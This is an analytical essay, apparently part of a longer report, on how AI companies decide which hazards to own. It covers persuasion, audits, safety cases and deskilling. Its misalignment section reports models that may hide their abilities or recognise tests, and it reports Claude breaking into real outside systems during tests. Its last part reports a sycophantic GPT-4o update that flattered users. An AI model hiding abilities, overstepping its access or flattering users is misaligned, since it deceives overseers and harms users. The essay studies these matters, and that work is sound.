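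OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving out persuasion: it did not fit the criteria, given the company's definition of severe harm, and many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's contributions to those solutions included a seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that develops labels showing where digital content came from, and support for state laws on the same subject. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three other arrangements for handling persuasion inside the company: the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave; a ban on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying; and investigations of misuse.

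Fortune (2025) found safety experts divided over the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards, while others worried about the changes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook".

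He has a good point, and the framework supports it. For models with dangerous biological skills, it recommends that OpenAI contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness, and for dangerous hacking skills, it recommends work on better cyberdefence policies. Both hazards need help from society, and OpenAI tracks them anyway. Content labels are also a rather weak answer to persuasion, because someone who finds a chatbot's argument convincing usually already knows that it came from a chatbot.

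The argument from the criteria is harder to dismiss. OpenAI did not go through them one by one, but it is possible to guess how persuasion would fare:

- A path from mass persuasion to thousands of deaths is plausible, through a rigged election or a war, but it is long and involves many human decisions.
- Researchers can measure how far a model changes opinions. Whether that closely follows the potential for severe harm is much less certain.
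- Propaganda is old, but the wording of the "net new" criterion covers an old harm on a new scale or at a new price, which is exactly what OpenAI feared in 2023.
- A country can seldom rerun an election, though voters can usually change the government at the next one.

On this reading, persuasion fails mainly on severity, and partly on measurability. A reasonable person could disagree about both.

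In 2023, the old category included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. The 2025 version keeps both, with deception in a research category about models that undermine their safeguards and social engineering in one about models that act alone for long periods. So OpenAI still studied persuasion as a step towards some other catastrophe, but it dropped persuasion of the public as a harm in its own right.

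### What other organisations chose

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The framework also starts from severe harm. The company works out how a model could cause such harm, then sets "critical capability levels", the lowest levels of skill at which a model could contribute to it. Other levels cover weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be a likely result.

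Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on chemical and biological weapons and on AI that could automate research. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic recognised the danger of highly persuasive models but judged that nobody yet understood the capability well enough to justify commitments. By 2026 Anthropic had a threshold for harmful manipulation, though its test of Mythos 5.1 was inconclusive.

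The three companies agree on the core hazards, including biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. They disagree about persuasion, where the harm is more diffuse and the tests are worse. Google DeepMind starts from severe harm and still includes manipulation, so a focus on catastrophes did not require OpenAI to leave persuasion out.

The EU partly took this decision away from the companies. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI included the hazard again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the European code and a Californian law on frontier AI. This document does not replace the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

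The new document divides most hazards into three tiers, from modest help to near-full independence from human experts. The table compares how it and the two earlier versions of the Preparedness Framework treat each hazard.

| Hazard | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
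| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Listed, with threat models still under study |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, as part of autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control, which has three tiers |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked, as part of autonomy | Research | No separate entry, but loss of control covers evading a developer's control |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Neither | Listed, with no tiers |

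OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new as a systemic risk, the EU's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the danger. This is a little odd, because OpenAI had published four levels of persuasion in 2023 and rated its models against them. Novelty also cannot be the full explanation, because OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory too, and it still wrote three of them.

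### Harm counted by the incident

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its severity threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its 2026 document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The far lower numbers ought to bring in more hazards, but the single-incident condition excludes harm spread thinly over many people.

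Suppose a chatbot tends to talk people out of a vaccine. Ten million people hear its arguments, and 1% of them, or 100,000, decide against vaccination. If one in 500 of these people dies as a result, the chatbot has contributed to 200 deaths, four times the threshold. These deaths would not count because they happen separately, in different towns over many months, whereas an explosion that killed 60 people in one afternoon would count.

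The same applies to financial losses. If hackers use a model to shut down a payment network and cause $1.2 billion in losses, the incident passes the $1 billion threshold. If 5,000 gangs use the same model to write more convincing fraudulent messages, and each gang takes $600,000 from its victims, the total loss is $3 billion, but the largest incident is at most 0.06% of the threshold. If one gang had stolen the whole $3 billion in one campaign, someone could reasonably call it a single incident, even though the victims would have lost the same amount.

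Hazards that miss the threshold can still qualify, because OpenAI's definition also covers other foreseeable risks of severe harm. This is how manipulation can be in the document. But staff can check a hazard against a number, whereas they have to argue for including one that depends on the broader wording. A sensible reason to count by the incident is that investigators can examine an explosion or a cyberattack and find out what the model contributed. With the vaccine, they would have to show statistically that people who talked to the chatbot died more often than similar people who did not, and then rule out other causes.

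The 2025 framework has no such condition, so in principle the deaths could add up over time, but 200 deaths or $3 billion would be far below its threshold.

### What experiments on persuasion have found

Two experiments from 2026 help in assessing whether OpenAI was right. Both came out more than a year after its decision, so they cannot show whether the decision was reasonable at the time, but they are useful for judging the present framework.

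*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these results are clearly above "medium", which meant no better than typical human writing or a conversation with a random person. It is impossible to tell whether they reach "high", because OpenAI never explained how to recognise a country-wide change agent. An AI three times as persuasive as a canvasser, holding millions of conversations at once instead of visiting one household at a time, might have the effect of a national campaign, or its effect might shrink once opponents used the same technology.

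*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants that tested for a more insidious effect. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

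This small effect should reassure anyone who fears that a chatbot could quietly change its users' opinions through everyday conversations. The effect may be small because people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A small average effect can still matter if it applies to enough people. An average shift of one point across 100 million users is roughly like changing a million minds, but that assumes the result holds for other topics, and for votes as well as opinions.

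The danger seems to lie more in persuasion that people know about. A campaign, a fraudster or a foreign government does not need to hide that it wants something. It needs a tireless speaker who is more persuasive than a professional, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can now be one. This partly favours OpenAI's approach, since an organised campaign leaves more traces for investigators than a slight bias in millions of ordinary chats.

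Neither experiment measured severe harm, and a sceptic could fairly say that raising donations is far from overthrowing a democracy. But tests for biological weapons have a similar gap, because no one lets a novice build a real weapon to see whether the model helps. OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring "proxies" for a dangerous capability, and relies on experts to judge what the results mean.

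Time is a bigger practical obstacle, because a company close to a launch tends to count a hazard as measurable only if it can be measured within days. OpenAI wants automated tests because it releases models more often than it used to. An experiment that takes eight weeks and thousands of volunteers does not fit that schedule. Anthropic tried simulated volunteers but could not interpret the result.

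### Is OpenAI an owner or a nominal owner?

OpenAI now names manipulation as a risk it manages. To own the hazard, it also needs the duty and ability to act, and someone to hold it to account if it fails.

OpenAI has a duty to address manipulation because it has adopted a European code that includes it. It also has a good deal of authority, since it trains the models, sets the rules for using them and can close accounts, and it has its own money. This is probably enough to make it a real owner of one part of the hazard, the influence operations that people run through its products. OpenAI investigates such operations and disrupts those it finds, and it argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against them than testing beforehand.

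That argument is reasonable but incomplete. A test before release can show how persuasive a model is, but not who will use it or for what. Promoting organ donation and spreading election lies may draw on the same persuasive ability. OpenAI can tell them apart by monitoring use, at least on its own servers.

OpenAI seems to own the hazard of the model's own persuasiveness in name only, because it lacks a method for judging that risk. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it decides whether a risk is acceptable partly by reviewing the tiers for each hazard, and it does not release a model whose remaining risk is too high. Manipulation, however, has no tiers. If next year's model were twice as persuasive as this year's, the framework would contain no rule for deciding whether that was too much, so staff who wanted to delay the release could not cite one, and outsiders could not show that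 the company had broken one.

OpenAI's 2025 arrangements do not fill this gap. A ban on political campaigning restricts users but does not limit the model's skill. The Model Spec does cover the model's behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version includes human agency among its five core values, so models should help people make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. The Spec is a useful goal for training, but it does not set the point at which failure would stop a launch.

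Anthropic is a little further along than OpenAI because it has a threshold and a test, though the test is unsatisfactory. Critics can therefore ask when it will have a better test and what it will do if a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI could get at least as far by writing one tier for manipulation and stating what it will do if a model reaches that tier.

### Are the criteria justified?

The best defence of OpenAI's criteria is that resources for safety work are limited, so it makes sense to apply the strictest rules to harms that may be irreversible. If a model turns out to be too persuasive, its developer can retrain it, restrict it or ban the people who misuse it, and those who were misled may change their minds again. None of these measures could reverse the deaths caused by a new pathogen that a model helped someone release. OpenAI also points out that its other safety work covers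 many lesser harms, so leaving a hazard out of the framework does not mean ignoring it.

Strict rules also need tests. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows what a testable threshold can achieve. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, and that it was pausing any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

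In further tests that OpenAI reported on 1 September, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor and also used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI rated the model Critical based on these results.

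It is hard to imagine the same thing happening over a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". No test could have shown OpenAI's staff when a model had reached that level, and a company under commercial pressure could easily have justified waiting. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its levels were speculative. Even if it had kept the persuasion category, the category might never have stopped a release.

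But whether a hazard is measurable depends a good deal on whether someone has paid to measure it. OpenAI has biological tests because it hired experts to write them, and it can supplement them with laboratory studies. Its research categories are partly meant to develop tests for hazards that lack them, but OpenAI did not make persuasion a research category. A year later, it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. If a company tracks only what it can already measure, and develops measurements only for hazards on its lists, a hazard left off those lists will tend to stay off them.

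Slow harms can be irreversible too, so the claim that catastrophic harms are the irreversible ones is also only partly true. Lead poisoning is slow, but some of the damage is permanent. A government that wins power through manipulation can change the electoral rules so that it never has to leave. The fifth criterion does not exclude such harms, because a harm can meet it by being either instantaneous or irremediable. They are more likely to fail the severity criterion, since slow harm is hard to add up and to attribute to a model, and so may never seem to reach thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

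The criteria also give little weight to likelihood. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to an average of 100 deaths. A chatbot that is certain to contribute to 200 deaths by arguing against a vaccine does more harm on average, but only the attack meets the severity threshold. Someone could still put the attack first, because a society can absorb scattered deaths more easily than a sudden disaster, and because the 1% estimate might be much too low. But that is a judgement about values and uncertainty, and it is built into the criteria without discussion.

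A moderate reform would keep the strict rules for tracked hazards and widen the research list. When Mowshowitz put the case for including persuasion to o3, an OpenAI model, it recommended at least restoring persuasion as a research category. The suggestion is good, although an AI model's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence. Restoring the category would have required OpenAI to develop a threat model and look for better tests, without delaying any launches. If OpenAI had done this in April 2025, it would have had 13 months to prepare before it published a governance framework with no tiers for manipulation.

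## Why are hazards that are easy to audit and cheap to reduce chosen first?

A developer that takes charge of a hazard has to pay to reduce it and convince customers, regulators and investors that it is doing so. Both are much easier for some hazards than for others.

### What an auditor needs

In an audit, a qualified outsider checks an organisation's claims against evidence. The auditor needs a system with clear boundaries, a claim about it that could turn out to be false, evidence an outsider can inspect, and someone accountable for the result.

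Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot won't help people make nerve gas. An auditor can test this by sending thousands of requests to a single system, the model and its filters, and reading the answers. If the chatbot does help, the developer can't blame anyone else. Now suppose someone suspects that chatbots are making students worse at writing. The students use several companies' products over many years, and no company has made any claim about their writing, so an auditor would not know which company to examine.

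*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to run OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits. The paper proposes that auditors concentrate on harms that someone can link directly to what a company did or failed to do. These include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, poor information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

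Brundage and colleagues did not design their proposal for auditing structural risks, which come from the way AI changes society, though they do not object to such audits. One of their examples of a structural risk is the gradual loss of skills.

They checked their list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI. The list covered all of them except those that involved no frontier system, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm. This check is weaker than it seems, because the database can only contain events, so it misses gradual harms such as a generation becoming slightly worse at mental arithmetic.

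### What each level of audit can establish

Audits vary in how much outsiders can rely on them, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives examples of what an auditor could conclude and might still miss at each level. Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Work involved | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
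|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months on one system, relying heavily on what the company says | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Skills that only expert prompting brings out; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of work, with internal documents and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's test results, and the company followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
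| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and records | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including surprise inspections of buildings | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

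In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It treats the two highest levels as research projects for now.

An auditor at a higher level is better able to catch a company that is mistaken or lying. That is very useful for AI help with weapons, where the main worry is that a safeguard is missing or doesn't work. It is less useful when the company is honest but doesn't know the answer. For example, an AAL-4 auditor could verify every log of a companion chatbot and still not know whether its users had become lonelier.

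Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditors can drift towards what is "most legible" instead of what is most dangerous. An auditor might, for example, approve a company's well-behaved public chatbot while a riskier model runs inside the company with fewer restrictions. They propose auditing the whole company, which should reveal the internal model but won't help with a hazard that arises outside the company or between several companies.

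### Work that people reshape for the auditor

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described this drift more generally in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that most work is not naturally auditable, so organisations have to produce targets, records and control systems that an outsider can check. Auditors then often inspect the control systems and hardly look at the work.

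Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. In "decoupling", an organisation sets up an office that satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In "colonisation", people change their work to suit the auditors' measures, as when academics start writing whatever kind of paper counts in the next assessment.

Engineers at a decoupled AI developer might fill in a flawless release checklist after the launch, when it can no longer affect the release. In a colonised developer, the safety team would work hard and honestly on the hazards that have a pass mark. Colonisation is probably the greater danger for hazards without owners, because it can happen without anyone doing anything wrong.

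A pass mark can also distort how a team handles a hazard it does own. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave people in a crisis without help.

Power's argument is mainly an interpretation of British public life, and it doesn't establish how often audits do more harm than good. Sometimes just preparing for an audit reveals a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff were assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, when they noticed a set that the search had missed, which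 contained a fourth incident.

### Who decides what a safety case covers?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their frameworks. An auditor at AAL-2 would check most or all of the company's safety case, if it has one, so whoever chooses the hazards in the safety case decides much of what the auditor will examine.

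Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, ask who that should be, and find that nobody has settled the question for frontier AI. One influential approach covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This leaves out the psychological harm a model might do through sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, on this view, giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions. Safety engineers usually start instead by identifying what could cause harm, then estimate how likely and how bad it would be.

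Some risk always remains, and the risk owner decides whether to accept it. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer uses human ratings to train a model not to help with weapons. The same training can make the model more sycophantic, and the risk owner may choose to accept that. The trade may well be sensible, but the users get the flattery. If the safety case covers only catastrophes, nobody has to record the trade.

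Feakins and colleagues propose that regulators and users help decide how much risk to tolerate. They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

### Three costs

Even strict safety regimes consider cost. British regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company can stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. For an AI hazard, the company has to consider the cost of testing for it, the cost of reducing it, and the revenue lost by reducing it.

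Testing is often the smallest of these costs. The AAL-1 estimate of up to $600,000 is trivial for a leading developer. Testing can also remain manageable at a very large scale. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found nothing else as serious. This was feasible because the company already had the transcripts and an AI could read them. A study of whether people lose skills by using a chatbot would need volunteers, a comparison group and probably several years.

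Reducing a hazard takes staff time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company had spent months trying to make its biology filters block fewer legitimate requests. The filters cost Anthropic more in lost business. According to his reply to a critic, which thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors use them as a selling point for their own models. Anthropic also had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months. He was defending Anthropic's record, so he had a reason to stress its sacrifices, but they do not look small.

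A content filter costs far less than a measure that makes people use the product less. A hypothetical free chatbot earns $10 billion a year from advertising, in proportion to the time people spend with it. A filter against weapons requests blocks one conversation in a thousand. If the company loses all the revenue from those conversations, the filter costs it $10 million a year. To reduce emotional dependence, the company could have the chatbot wind up long conversations and suggest calling a friend. Even if that change took only an afternoon to build, a resulting 5% drop in total time would cost $500 million a year, 50 times as much as the filter.

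Most customers would never notice a good filter for weapons-related requests, but a measure against dependence on AI has to change the behaviour of heavy users, who may be the company's best customers.

Whether a company can afford to reduce a hazard depends on how it makes its money as well as on the hazard. A customer who pays a flat monthly fee and chats less costs less to serve, so the company could even gain if the customer doesn't cancel. A company that sells subscriptions to employers might therefore adopt a limit on chatting that would ruin one that sells advertisements.

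### Scoring eight hazards

If attention goes first to hazards that are measurable, catastrophic, auditable and affordable to reduce, hazards with more of these features should be more likely to have owners. The table scores eight hazards from 0 (hardly at all) to 2 (clearly). The scores are the author's judgement, and "catastrophic" refers to the harm a single event could do.

| Hazard | Measurable | Catastrophic | Auditable | Affordable | Total | Owner? |
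|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Yes, leading developers for their own models |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Yes, leading developers for their own models |
| Discrimination in hiring | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Yes, mostly the employers that use the tools |
| Misalignment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes, leading developers for their own models |
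| Mass persuasion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | In part |
| Failures between different companies' agents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Not on the open internet |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | In part |
| Loss of skills | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

The order roughly matches what the claim predicts, since every hazard with a total of five or more has an owner and the others have at most a partial owner. But the author knew who owned each hazard before scoring it, and eight hazards is a very small sample. Another person could easily score several of them a point higher or lower.

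Scores in the auditable column predict ownership almost as well as the total scores do, partly because auditing and ownership both require, by definition, somebody who answers for the result. Ownership can also make a hazard easier to audit, because a company that takes on a hazard starts to make claims and keep records, which an auditor needs. A low score for auditability may therefore be a result of having no owner as well as a reason for it.

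### Discrimination and the law

Discrimination has the lowest possible score for catastrophe, yet large companies widely acknowledge it, most likely because of the law. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, and the tool passes 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is only two-thirds of the men's, so the employer would be expected to explain the gap. The employer has all the records, the calculation takes a few minutes, and a rejected applicant can sue.

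Legal exposure therefore looks like a fifth selection pressure. It is more useful to keep it separate from affordability, because a legislature can change a company's legal exposure without changing the hazard. The two do overlap, since a lawsuit makes doing nothing more expensive.

This explanation can also be tested. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. If legal exposure drives the attention, American employers should have become less careful about their hiring tools since then, at least where they don't fear private lawsuits or state law. If they have stayed just as careful, reputation or conviction must matter more than the table suggests.

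### Misalignment

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Misalignment is hard to audit because a capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave well during the test. Leading developers have still taken responsibility for this hazard. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally.

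Anthropic has gone further than most in setting out its reasoning. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first assessment of the risk, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". They noted that Anthropic's safety policy had until then mainly dealt with misuse by people. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low", as ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the new rating on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as the models hiding their abilities better, or recognising tests more often, than the company believes.

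In October, three METR researchers published an assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples left out of the public version, they also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

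The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review fell well short of an AAL-2 audit. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. More seriously, a reassurance based on weak models stops being valid as the models improve. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument was sound, but they could not inspect what a model was really aiming at. Brundage and colleagues expect unknown weaknesses in alignment methods to remain a source of doubt even at AAL-3.

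Better access helps up to a point. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff for a later review of the danger that AI will automate research. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier version of Anthropic's case on this subject did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up in the company's research. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, so its independence is less of a concern than its access.

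Companies take responsibility for misalignment even though they cannot convincingly show that they have reduced it. They do so partly because it could be severe, which worries some of their staff a great deal. The developer also bears more of the harm from misalignment than it does when a chatbot weakens its users' skills, because a misaligned agent inside the company can damage its own code and research, and an agent that ignores instructions is a poor product. The developer also has clear authority over the model.

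The other odd result in the table is that failures between different companies' agents score higher than emotional dependence, yet have no owner on the open internet. This is because a chatbot company can change its own chatbot, but nobody has authority over both agents. None of the four pressures accounts for this difference in authority.

### A comparison with pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency checked its own priorities in *Unfinished Business* (1987). About 75 of its senior managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and effects on welfare, such as damage to property. They deliberately ignored how hard or expensive each problem would be to control. The agency's actual priorities were closer to public concern than to the experts' rankings.

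Hazardous waste sites got a great deal of effort and money, although experts ranked them fairly low. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects inside houses, ranked near the top of the cancer list but got little of either. The rankings relied heavily on judgement because the data were poor, and the public may have had good reasons to disagree with them. People may reasonably object more to a chemical company's waste than to a gas that nobody put there.

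The study supports the general idea that organisations do not simply start with the largest risks, but it does not fit the four-part claim well. Waste sites were extremely expensive to clean up, but Congress had responded to public alarm about them with laws that obliged the EPA to act. Radon was easy to measure with a cheap kit, and the EPA believed it caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year. However, those deaths came one at a time, and there was no polluter to regulate.

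This suggests that legal exposure for AI hazards may often result from public concern, so hazards too gradual to alarm anyone may create little of it. Radon did get its own law in 1988, which gave the EPA money and duties to help states and inform the public, but no power to make homeowners fix their houses.

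## Who is responsible for chatbots' effects on users' minds and skills?

Chatbots may do much of their harm to one person at a time, and the company behind each chatbot could change the product. Researchers and developers knew about three effects on users before any company, court or regulator took charge of them. Some users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and withdraw from other people. Some develop delusions that a sycophantic model agrees with. People who hand a task to a chatbot may also gradually lose the ability to do it themselves, which researchers call deskilling.

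OpenAI studied users' emotional dependence on chatbots before it tested new models for this risk. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which the MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less with real people and depended on it more. OpenAI had other research on emotional reliance under way, but in April 2025 it was still not using that research to decide whether a model was ready for release.

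### What developers and researchers studied

To measure how much attention these hazards received, Chalkidis and Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen searched for keywords in the technical documents that seven developers published about their models between 2022 and 2025, and in the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences. The developers wrote about discrimination and hate speech from the start, and increasingly about weapons and cyberattacks. Deskilling and addiction hardly featured.

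Of the roughly 18,000 papers the conferences published in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety and 10 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. None was about deskilling.

A keyword search can miss much relevant work. Chalkidis and Søgaard's published keyword list for deskilling has only three entries: "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment they discuss, has none of these terms in its title. Another of their sources, a survey about critical thinking at work, appeared at a conference on human-computer interaction that they did not search. The newest OpenAI document in the search dates from August 2025, two months before the company published its main work on mental health. However, they counted a developer as considering a topic even if it only discussed the topic, which makes the silence on deskilling more striking.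 They present the results as rough trends, and better keywords would probably narrow the gap but not close it.

They propose five reasons for the neglect, and say in a footnote that the list is heavily based on their own perception:

- The law already obliges companies to deal with some hazards, such as discrimination and illegal content.
- Companies want customers to trust the product and feel comfortable with it, so they work on factual errors and offensive text.
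- Some harms are tangible. Anyone can point to an abusive sentence on a screen, but a slowly weakening memory is hard to notice.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they expect quick progress, and judging one answer is easier than following a person through months of conversations.
- Academics increasingly follow the AI industry, which has more money and computing power and hires many of their colleagues.

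The first four resemble the pressures of legal exposure, cost and measurability already seen in frontier safety frameworks and audits. The fifth is new, but the evidence for it is mixed. The pattern was similar at a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes critics of the industry, where one would expect less deference to companies. Perhaps the subject is simply hard to study. The list also omits severity, which must explain much of the attention to weapons.

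### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses on several signals at once and makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have added to the effect.

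OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The update generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though staff also checked answers about suicide and health. Experienced employees talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it.

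OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test results and happy users and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

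The trial with users was a particularly poor check, because a person who enjoys flattery will rate it highly. The people exposed to the hazard were therefore supplying the evidence that the product was good. OpenAI had the authority and means to correct the problem. Staff could see it by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. But OpenAI was only a nominal owner of the hazard, because it lacked a method for detecting it before release.

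OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some volunteers try new versions early. It also promised to let problems with personality and other behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. The last promise matters most because the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had.

### Families and states go to court

The older version of GPT-4o stayed in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. By then OpenAI faced a series of lawsuits over it.

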